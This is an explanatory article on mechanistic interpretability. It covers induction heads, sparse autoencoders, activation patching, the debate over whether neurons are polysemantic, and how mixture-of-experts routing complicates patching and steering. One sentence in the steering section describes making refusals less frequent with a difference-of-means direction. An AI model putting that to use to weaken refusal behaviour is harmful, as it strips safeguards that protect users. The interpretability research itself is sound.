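# Do changes in how AI models are built and trained undo what is known about their internals?

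## What is known about model internals, and what a reset would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose a language model's architecture, data and training procedure, but they do not write the algorithms it runs. Those algorithms emerge during training as patterns in billions of numerical parameters, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the patterns do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as more precise control. The paper divides the work into breaking a network into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the description is right.

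Most of the detailed results concern transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers developed and tested methods for studying model internals predominantly on transformers trained to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one). The models that researchers know best are also dense, meaning they use all their parameters on every token. They take only text, and most experiments gave them short inputs.

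Developers have since changed how they build and train models in several ways. Many models now contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Many accept images or very long inputs. Some use recurrent layers, which compress earlier input into a state of fixed size, in place of most attention layers. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This may alter the network, and it adds to what researchers need to explain. The cases below start with an older change, the move from image-recognition networks to language transformers, and then take these changes one at a time. "Paradigm" here means a way of building and training models, a plainer sense than the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's. A reset is a loss of applicable understanding caused by a change of paradigm, and it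 may be partial. Whether each change forces researchers to start over, as some argue, depends on exactly what understanding is lost.

### One token through a dense transformer

Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and suppose that each word is one token. The network begins by looking up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, for every token. Each of these vectors is the start of a residual stream: the running vector, one per token position, that every layer reads from and adds to. The description goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on entering layer $\ell$, then

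$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added. This description leaves out some rescaling steps. Because the contributions are summed, researchers can study what a single component contributed, and much of the field's method depends on this.

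Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to give every position a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term and the key like a label. To update the last "cat", the head compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including it, then turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at that position.

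The MLP works on each position separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry (in the original design it sets negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original size. Researchers call the entries of the long list neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at "cat" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These logits give the probabilities of the next token.

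### The induction head

A sensible continuation of the example is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism for this kind of copying in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The mechanism predicts "B" after the sequence "A B ... A", and it requires two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" now contains the information that "cat" came just before. The later one is the induction head. At the second "cat", its query matches positions that contain this information, so it attends to "sat" and raises its logit. A model with a single attention layer cannot do this, because the induction head depends on the previous-token head's output. The rule works for any A and B, so the heads have not simply memorised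 a table of word pairs.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned the finding into a test that researchers can run on larger models. They feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so knowledge of language doesn't help it predict the next one. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying).

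They also made a much broader claim, that induction heads and looser versions of them might account for most in-context learning, the tendency of models to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 experiments in which they removed attention heads. Induction heads formed in the same brief phase of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLPs, they had mainly correlations, and they rated that evidence medium. This well-known result about dense transformers was therefore a plausible extrapolation from small models to the sizes that matter most in practice.

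### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are convenient to study because they are built into the architecture, but they often make poor units of explanation. A single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads do too. Researchers therefore look for features, which Barez and colleagues define as geometric structures in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that predict the presence of some concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. In practice, these structures are often directions. The "preceded by cat" mark would be a feature in this sense.

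The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles, so features can share the space with little interference as long as few are active together. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis. Mixed neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and the tools researchers use to separate features can return interpretable ones even where there is no superposition.

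The best-known of those tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z,$$

where $z$ has many more entries than $h$. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that few entries of $z$ differ from zero on any one token. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is then a candidate feature, and researchers (or a language model working for them) label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. SAEs fitted to the outputs of attention layers have found families of features, some of which match the behaviour of induction heads.

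An SAE is specific to one place in one model, and even there its dictionary of features is not unique. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although frequent and clear-cut features tend to recur. A feature's label is therefore better read as part of one workable description of the model than as the name of a natural part of it.

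### Circuits, patching and steering

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the previous-token head connected to the induction head. Researchers intervene on a proposed circuit to test whether it does what they think.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one recorded on another input and measures the effect on the output. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The dog sat on the mat. The cat" and records what the previous-token head writes at "sat". The researcher then runs the original text, with "cat" in both places, and inserts the recorded activation at the same point. The position of "sat" now carries the mark "preceded by dog", the induction head finds no match, and the logit of "sat" should fall. In general, if $M$ is a measure of the output such as that logit, the importance of a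 set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the normal run and the second term comes from a run with the replacement values $\tilde h_S$ in place of the components' own. Setting the replacement to zero gives the cruder test known as ablation.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction $v$ to its activations $h$, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If someone added the "preceded by cat" direction at the position of "mat", the induction head should also attend there, and the model should become more likely to predict "mat" next. Researchers more often steer broad traits, such as refusal. They average the activations on prompts that a model refuses, subtract the average on prompts that it answers, and use the difference as $v$ to make refusals more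 or less frequent.

All of these interventions give causal evidence, but that evidence is limited. Steering can work through side effects that have little to do with the supposed mechanism. A circuit that suffices for the test examples can miss edge cases and parallel routes, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Any estimate of how much knowledge a new design has undone should take into account that this knowledge was already incomplete.

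### Four kinds of knowledge

The material so far contains four kinds of knowledge, which people tend to lump together when they talk of understanding being lost.

- *General hypotheses* are claims about networks at large. Superposition is one.
- *Methods* are procedures for finding things out, such as activation patching or the recipe for training an SAE.
- *Trained tools* are the products of applying such a recipe to a particular model, for instance an SAE with its fitted dictionary and labels.
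- *Particular findings* are statements about what a component or circuit does, such as "this head is an induction head".

General ideas such as superposition, methods such as ablation, and findings about particular components can each fail while the others hold. Gao and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. The neurons of these networks are less mixed and their circuits much smaller, so superposition explains less about them, but ablation still works on them and confirmed the circuits. Patching can be harder to interpret in a mixture-of-experts model, whether or not the model uses superposition, because a patch in one layer may change which experts the router picks later. Tigges and colleagues (2024) showed that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists.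 A claim that a particular head does induction then becomes false even though some heads still do it, and the method that identified the original head can locate the new ones.

Of the four, trained tools go out of date most easily, for a reason that has little to do with paradigms. Nothing in the architecture singles out particular axes of the residual stream. One could rotate all its directions together, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the computation unchanged. Nothing therefore makes two training runs of the same design represent "preceded by cat" in the same direction, and an SAE fitted to one will not fit the other. An SAE fitted to one checkpoint, a snapshot that developers save during training, fits less well even on other checkpoints from the same run.

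Retraining an unchanged design serves as a control for every case. If a team trained the same dense transformer again from a new random start, it would lose its SAEs and its list of which head does what, but nobody would call the result a new paradigm. Only losses beyond these count as a paradigm-level reset. If the recipe for SAEs still works on a new design, the team only has to refit them. Refitting can take a lot of computing power. Barez and colleagues cite roughly 3,844 GPU-hours to fit a set of cross-layer transcoders (relatives of the SAE that cover the MLPs of all layers at once) to the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. But every new model requires refitting, even if its design is unchanged. The loss would go beyond refitting if the recipe produced poor dictionaries regardless of computing power, or if good dictionaries no longer helped to explain the behaviour of interest.

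How much else is likely to carry over depends on what separately trained networks have in common. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that networks converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, the claim that their internal representations converge too. They find the weak version better supported. If that is right, findings such as "there is an induction mechanism" should hold across more models than findings about a specific head or direction.

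### False, narrower or untested

A result from an older model may still hold in a new one, be false there, be true but cover less of what the model does, or be untested. These cases require different evidence.

To show that a result is false in the new model, researchers have to repeat the test and find no effect, and the test must be able to detect the effect if it exists. For induction heads, they could find that no head passes both the prefix-matching and copying tests, or that removing the heads that pass harms performance no more than removing the same number of heads at random. The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks often have redundant routes and other components can compensate for the removed heads. The case is much stronger if researchers also find what performs the heads' function instead.

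A result that still holds in a new model but covers less will pass the same tests and account for a smaller share of the behaviour on the same measure. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ordinary transformers that were learning to predict artificial token sequences from context. When researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing equally many random heads made little difference to any of them. The induction heads were causally important in all three models, but in the largest, either something else also contributed to the predictions or the procedure for identifying the heads missed some. Since this shortfall appeared between models of different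 sizes, a similar one in a new design would need a comparison with a dense model of similar size before it could be attributed to the design.

Coverage can also shrink while the old mechanism stays intact, because the model has started to do more. For example, induction heads may copy names and phrases exactly as before in a model that now works through a long proof, but the account of copying then explains a smaller part of what people want to know. Showing that coverage has shrunk in this way requires a stated set of behaviours and a measure of how many of them the known mechanisms explain, not just an impression that the new models are more complicated.

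A result is untested when nobody has run the experiment on the new design, or when the only experiments used a method that the design had made unreliable. Finding no valid test in the literature is not grounds for calling the result false, but an engineer who wants to monitor or control the new model cannot rely on it. How much has been lost depends on how well researchers had established the claim before. In large dense transformers, the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning rested on correlations in 2022, so researchers lose no certainty when nobody has tested it in a new architecture.

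## From image recognition networks to language transformers

The first detailed descriptions of circuits came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It scores a photograph against a thousand categories, such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used it in *Zoom In* to argue for three claims that they called speculative: neural networks consist of understandable features, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers, and for wheels and floppy ears in later layers.

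InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron detects the same pattern at every position in the image. A neuron's weights form small grids that show which earlier patterns excite or inhibit it, and where. Researchers could read some circuits almost directly from these grids. For example, window detectors excite a car-detecting neuron in the upper part of the grid, and wheel detectors excite it in the lower part.

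### What the move to transformers cost

Transformers date from 2017 and were already in wide use when *Zoom In* appeared. Interpretability researchers began studying them in earnest over the next two years, but could not describe them the way *Zoom In* described the car circuit. The weight between a wheel detector and a car detector is a fixed number that applies to every photograph, whereas the strength of the connection between two positions in an attention layer depends on the text. A head's weights determine how it computes queries and keys, but finding out whether the head moves information from "sat" to "cat" requires running the model on the text.

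The residual stream causes a different difficulty because it lets any layer of a transformer read what any earlier layer has written, whereas a circuit in InceptionV1 runs from one layer to the next. The stream also has no special axes, so it contains nothing like a neuron that a researcher could pick out and label. Elhage and colleagues therefore had to find a new way to describe attention heads, with one matrix for where a head attends and another for what it copies. They set aside the MLPs, whose neurons most resemble those of InceptionV1.

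Researchers also had to replace an important method for studying neurons in image networks, which was to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a neuron responded strongly. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so researchers now mostly read the passages on which a neuron or feature is most active.

The specific findings about InceptionV1 were of no use for explaining language models, which is a greater loss than retraining would cause. A team that retrained InceptionV1 would expect to find curve detectors again, in different places, but a model that reads only text has no curves to detect. Because the architecture and the type of input changed together, one cannot tell from this case how much of the loss came from attention and the residual stream.

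### What researchers took with them

The more general ideas survived. Researchers kept the feature as their unit of explanation and still aimed to find circuits, but they came to identify a feature with a direction in the activations instead of a single neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), for example, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features of this kind from a one-layer transformer.

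The universality hypothesis carried over to language models in a more abstract form. For image networks, it had meant that features such as curve detectors recur from one network to another. For language models, it holds up best in its weak version, that different models share algorithms. Induction heads, which appear in transformers of many sizes, are some of the best evidence for this version.

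Olah and colleagues reported that some neurons in image networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, and the problem seemed to be worse in language models.

Researchers took about four years to rebuild a comparable research programme for language transformers. Barez and colleagues date the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. Models also grew enormously in that time, which explains an unknown part of the delay.

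### When the theory changes and the models do not

People can also lose confidence in an explanation without any change in how models are built. This isn't a reset in the sense used so far, though it's easy to mistake for one.

Networks trained on group operations, such as combining shuffles of five cards, provide a small example. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and has to predict the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that small networks solve such tasks with matrices. Each shuffle can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. The networks appeared to do roughly this, then compare the product with each possible answer.

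Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied similar networks and described a different algorithm. Shuffles can be sorted into blocks, for instance by where each sends the first card. They argued that the neurons track which block each input belongs to and use this to narrow down the answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found structure that both accounts had missed and gave a fuller explanation that partly united them. They also turned their explanation into a mathematical proof about each network's accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on five-item shuffles, the proof guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%. The earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee.

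Researchers had to revise their explanation twice, even though the task was fully specified, the networks were tiny, and both earlier teams had supported their explanations with causal tests. They will probably also have to revise some of what they believe about large language models, even if nobody changes how those models are built.

### Sharkey's two waves

Lee Sharkey, lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has described the whole field as going through revisions of this kind. His *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) borrows its terms from Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean a shared set of theories, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. In periods of normal science, researchers use the paradigm to solve puzzles. Anomalies, which are observations that are hard to explain within the paradigm, accumulate until the field enters a crisis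 and people openly question its basic assumptions. Eventually most researchers move to a paradigm that explains the anomalies better.

Sharkey believes that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of thought with artificial neural networks). In 1959, neuroscientists were already looking for the stimuli that make a neuron fire, and they destroyed or cooled parts of brains to see what would stop working long before anyone ablated an attention head. If he is right, the basic methods had already carried over from brains to computers before the field moved from InceptionV1 to transformers.

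A method can be applied to a new system without working there. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), a post that takes the opposite view of the field, cites a thought experiment about microprocessors, which engineers understand completely. In it, disabling parts of a chip one at a time, as researchers do with networks, fails to reveal how the chip is organised.

Sharkey identifies smaller paradigms within the inherited one and calls them waves. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and includes the work on InceptionV1. Many people doubted that neural networks contained any interesting structure, so simply demonstrating some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that ended this wave, although neuroscientists had known of similar cells in brains for years. The second wave began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition in toy models, and sparse autoencoders soon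 followed as the proposed remedy.

The second wave began just as researchers were turning to language models, but the anomaly behind the change of theory was older. By Sharkey's account, researchers had noticed polysemantic neurons in image networks by 2016, and these neurons would have needed an explanation even if transformers had never been invented.

He thinks a crisis in the second wave had begun by 2025. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. A small dictionary misses some features, and the features in a large one are not basic units because they can be broken down further. Attempts to use SAE features for practical tasks have had mixed results. Chris Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, recalls that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Researchers found all of these problems in ordinary transformers.

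To resolve them, Sharkey tentatively proposes parameter decomposition, which his team has helped develop. It splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original network. Each component should carry out one mechanism, and any given input should need as few components as possible. Because the components have to add up to the whole network, they cannot leave any mechanism out. Sharkey says current methods are not scalable or robust enough to show that the approach works in practice.

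Readers can reasonably disagree about how seriously to take the word "crisis". Potts points out that researchers in post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) also ran into trouble and simply kept working.

### Were the neurons tangled at all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish the problem of polysemantic neurons, argued that the field had largely misread the evidence. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he claims that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers can study them directly, without first fitting something like an SAE.

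He starts with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now considers a detector of V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car both have a pointed outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), the same neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction. The Hindustan Times (2026) adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. The images that the neuron doesn't respond to help support the new reading, because people can often find something that a few images have in common after seeing them.

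Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He blames InceptionV1's confusing final layers on poor architecture and weak tools. After making ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, he judged 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had originally found almost none. If this holds up, a change in how networks are built made them easier to understand, even though nobody intended it to.

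He attributes most of what still looks like arbitrary mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to further, related patterns during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything* (2026) describes another neuron, which fired mainly on "pr" but also on web addresses encoded as apparently random characters. When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr".

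The figures for language models do not all measure the same thing. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, and the Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

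Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model. He counts by "neuron pole": each neuron has two poles, because it can be active in a positive or a negative direction. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The models and tests both differ. Even within GPT-2 XL, one test uses a numerical prediction of activity and the other a judgement about meaning, so a vague but correct explanation could fail the first and pass the second. The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so the definition of "one meaning" matters much more than sample size. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how one counts weak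 activations and what one treats as a single thing.

### Objections and later tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected mainly to Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning. IBTimes UK reports that he thought it too loose, still considered several of the examples polysemantic, and found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. He also doubts that labels for neurons can ever guarantee a complete account. In an example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

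Others doubted how much the essay had explained. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

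Even if every neuron had a single meaning, that also would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their output directions have to share that space. Cammarata's evidence bears most directly on whether individual neurons combine unrelated things.

The technical paper he had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. The researchers compare neurons with random directions and test their descriptions in several ways, including by simulating a neuron's activity and by writing inputs meant to activate it. These tests are stricter than asking whether a neuron's examples seem to belong together. The researchers also allow a neuron to have several modes,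 such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which partly concedes Nanda's point. Independent tests are particularly important because all the authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, which had held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026).

Some independent support came before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do, and used the neurons to trace circuits. That weakens one of the main reasons for fitting an SAE, although people may not be able to understand a sparse description.

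Two weeks after the Goodfire paper, Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs. They also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact.

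The results were less one-sided in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also require no dictionary, so a team that retrained its model could skip fitting a new SAE, which takes a lot of compute, though it would still have to label the neurons again.

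## Mixture-of-experts models

The switch from InceptionV1 to language transformers changed both the architecture and the type of input. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are a cleaner test because they usually keep a dense transformer's attention layers and residual stream and replace only the MLPs. The replacements are smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), such models may use only 2–15% of their parameters on a given token.

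### How a router chooses experts

The router is usually a single matrix $W_r$ with one row for each expert. If $x$ is the residual stream at some position on entering the layer, the router computes a score for every expert, $s = W_r x$. It keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that sum to one. The output of the layer is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

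$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

Each $E_i$ is an ordinary MLP. The layer adds $y$ to the residual stream, as a dense layer adds the output of its MLP. The experts not selected for a token do not run on it.

*Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives this formula for Mixtral, an open model in which each token uses two of the eight experts in each layer. Some models instead calculate the weights before they discard the low-scoring experts, so the remaining weights add up to less than one, and some also have a shared expert that processes every token. Developers usually add a penalty during training that spreads tokens across the experts, because otherwise a few experts end up processing nearly all the tokens.

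Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the router gives the experts scores of (2.0, 1.5, 1.4, 0) at some position. The router picks experts 1 and 2, with weights $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{1.5}) \approx 0.62$ and 0.38. Expert 3 contributes nothing, even though it scored only 0.1 less than expert 2.

### Why patching becomes ambiguous

In the earlier example, a researcher replaced what the previous-token head writes at "sat", changing the mark at that position from "preceded by cat" to "preceded by dog". In a dense model, every later MLP at that position applies the same weights to the changed activation. In an MoE model, the later routers also compute their scores from the changed activation, so they may pick different experts. If the logit of "sat" then falls, the induction head may have lost its match, or the model may have run different experts whose outputs lowered the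 logit. Barez and colleagues list this ambiguity among the main technical obstacles to studying MoE models.

Suppose the patch changes the scores in the four-expert layer to (2.0, 1.4, 1.5, 0). Two scores have moved by 0.1 each, and the weights are still 0.62 and 0.38, but expert 3 has replaced expert 2. In a dense MLP, a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the output, but the output of an MoE layer can jump at the point where two experts swap places.

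Researchers can separate the two effects with an extra run that combines the patched activation with the original routing. Let $y(x, r)$ be the output for activation $x$ and routing $r$, meaning the chosen experts and their weights, and let $\tilde x$ and $\tilde r$ be the patched activation and the routing that results from it. Then

$$y(\tilde x, \tilde r) - y(x, r) = \underbrace{\big[y(\tilde x, r) - y(x, r)\big]}_{\text{routing held fixed}} + \underbrace{\big[y(\tilde x, \tilde r) - y(\tilde x, r)\big]}_{\text{through routing}}.$$

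To put numbers on this, measure each expert by what it would add to the logit of "sat" if it had a weight of one. On the original activation, let expert 1 add 1 and expert 2 add 2. On the patched activation, let expert 1 still add 1, while expert 2 adds 1.5 and expert 3 adds −1. With the rounded weights, the layer contributes

- 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 2 = 1.38 in the original run,
- 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 1.5 = 1.19 with the patch and the original routing, and
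- 0.62 × 1 − 0.38 × 1 = 0.24 with the patch and the new routing.

The patch lowers the contribution by 1.14. It would have lowered the contribution by only 0.19 if routing had been held fixed, and the other 0.95 comes from the patch's effect on routing.

This split depends on the order of the steps, however. Suppose a researcher changes the routing first and the activation second. If expert 3 also adds −1 on the original activation, the routing change accounts for the whole 1.14. The activation change accounts for none of it, because it only affected expert 2, which is no longer running. Both calculations are correct, so a statement such as "83% of the effect passes through routing" means little without the order of the steps. The run with fixed routing is also artificial, since it forces a token through an expert that the router would have rejected.

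### How much routing changes in real models

*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares the effects of the same interventions under natural routing and with later expert sets held fixed, in two models. The interventions usually caused swaps like the one in the example, changing which experts the model used in an average of about 3.2 later layers in one model and 2.3 in the other. According to the paper, the ratio of the two effects should not be read as the share of the effect that passes through routing.

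It also reports a problem with a faster way to estimate the effects of patches. Running a model again for every possible patch is slow, so researchers often use derivatives, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. In the MoE models, extra derivative steps did not close the gap between estimated and actual effects under natural routing. This is expected if swaps cause the gap, because a derivative taken on one side of a jump contains no information about the other side.

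Some swaps between experts may mean very little. *Variational Routing* (2026) added small amounts of meaningless noise just before attention in one layer at a time, and the choice of experts often changed. The first two layers were especially unstable, as were several groups of later layers. A patch can therefore change the routing simply because two experts had nearly equal scores, even if it carries no information that the router normally responds to.

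Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, asked whether routing matters when a model judges if a step in a worked solution is correct. They tested nine MoE models on 290 pairs of solutions. In each pair, one solution was correct and the other made its first mistake at the step being judged. A simple classifier could often tell correct steps from mistaken ones using only the router scores. In eight of the models, it ranked a random mistaken step and a random correct step in the right order 80–88% of the time. When the researchers replaced the router scores in every MoE layer with those recorded from the other solution in the pair, the judgement shifted in all nine models.

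The models' routing contained information about correctness and also influenced their judgement of it, but the influence mostly did not depend on that information. The researchers tested this by taking routing scores from another problem and comparing the effect of scores from a correct step with that of scores from a mistaken one. The effects clearly differed in only one of the nine models. When the researchers instead replaced the whole residual stream at a single layer, the source mattered in eight. Without the comparison between correct and mistaken steps, the patching experiment would have wrongly suggested that the models use their routing to judge correctness.

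Steering has a similar problem, because adding a direction $v$ to the residual stream changes the router's scores by $W_r v$. *RARE* (2026) proposes first removing the part of the steering vector that affects the scores, so that $W_r v = 0$ and the model uses the same experts at that layer as it would without steering. Most directions remain available, because a router with 128 experts depends on at most 128 directions in a space that typically has thousands. The method would weaken the steering if the model produces the trait partly by choosing different experts, and the altered activations can still affect routers in later layers.

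### Too many combinations to search

Circuits are also harder to find, because the number of expert sets that a layer could use grows very quickly with the number of experts. A layer that uses 8 of 256 experts has

$$\binom{256}{8} = \frac{256!}{8!\,248!} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14}$$

possible sets. The table gives the same calculation for four open models. Mixtral is the one described above. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, whose router *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes in detail. OLMoE-1B-7B is a research model with about 7 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1.3 billion per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion.

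| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Possible sets in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| A layer with 256 experts | 256 | 8 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |

These numbers are upper bounds, since a trained router may never select most of the sets. They also count the sets in only one layer, and the choices multiply across layers. Mixtral has 32 layers, so even 28 sets per layer give about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible routes for one token.

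On any one prompt, however, the model uses only one set of experts per token and layer. Someone explaining a single answer from OLMoE needs to examine eight experts per token in each layer, not 4.4 billion combinations. The number of possible combinations matters for other questions, such as whether an explanation holds across many prompts, or what the model would have predicted with different experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) addresses the second question by sampling alternative sets of experts at the final MoE layer and measuring how well each set predicts the next token.

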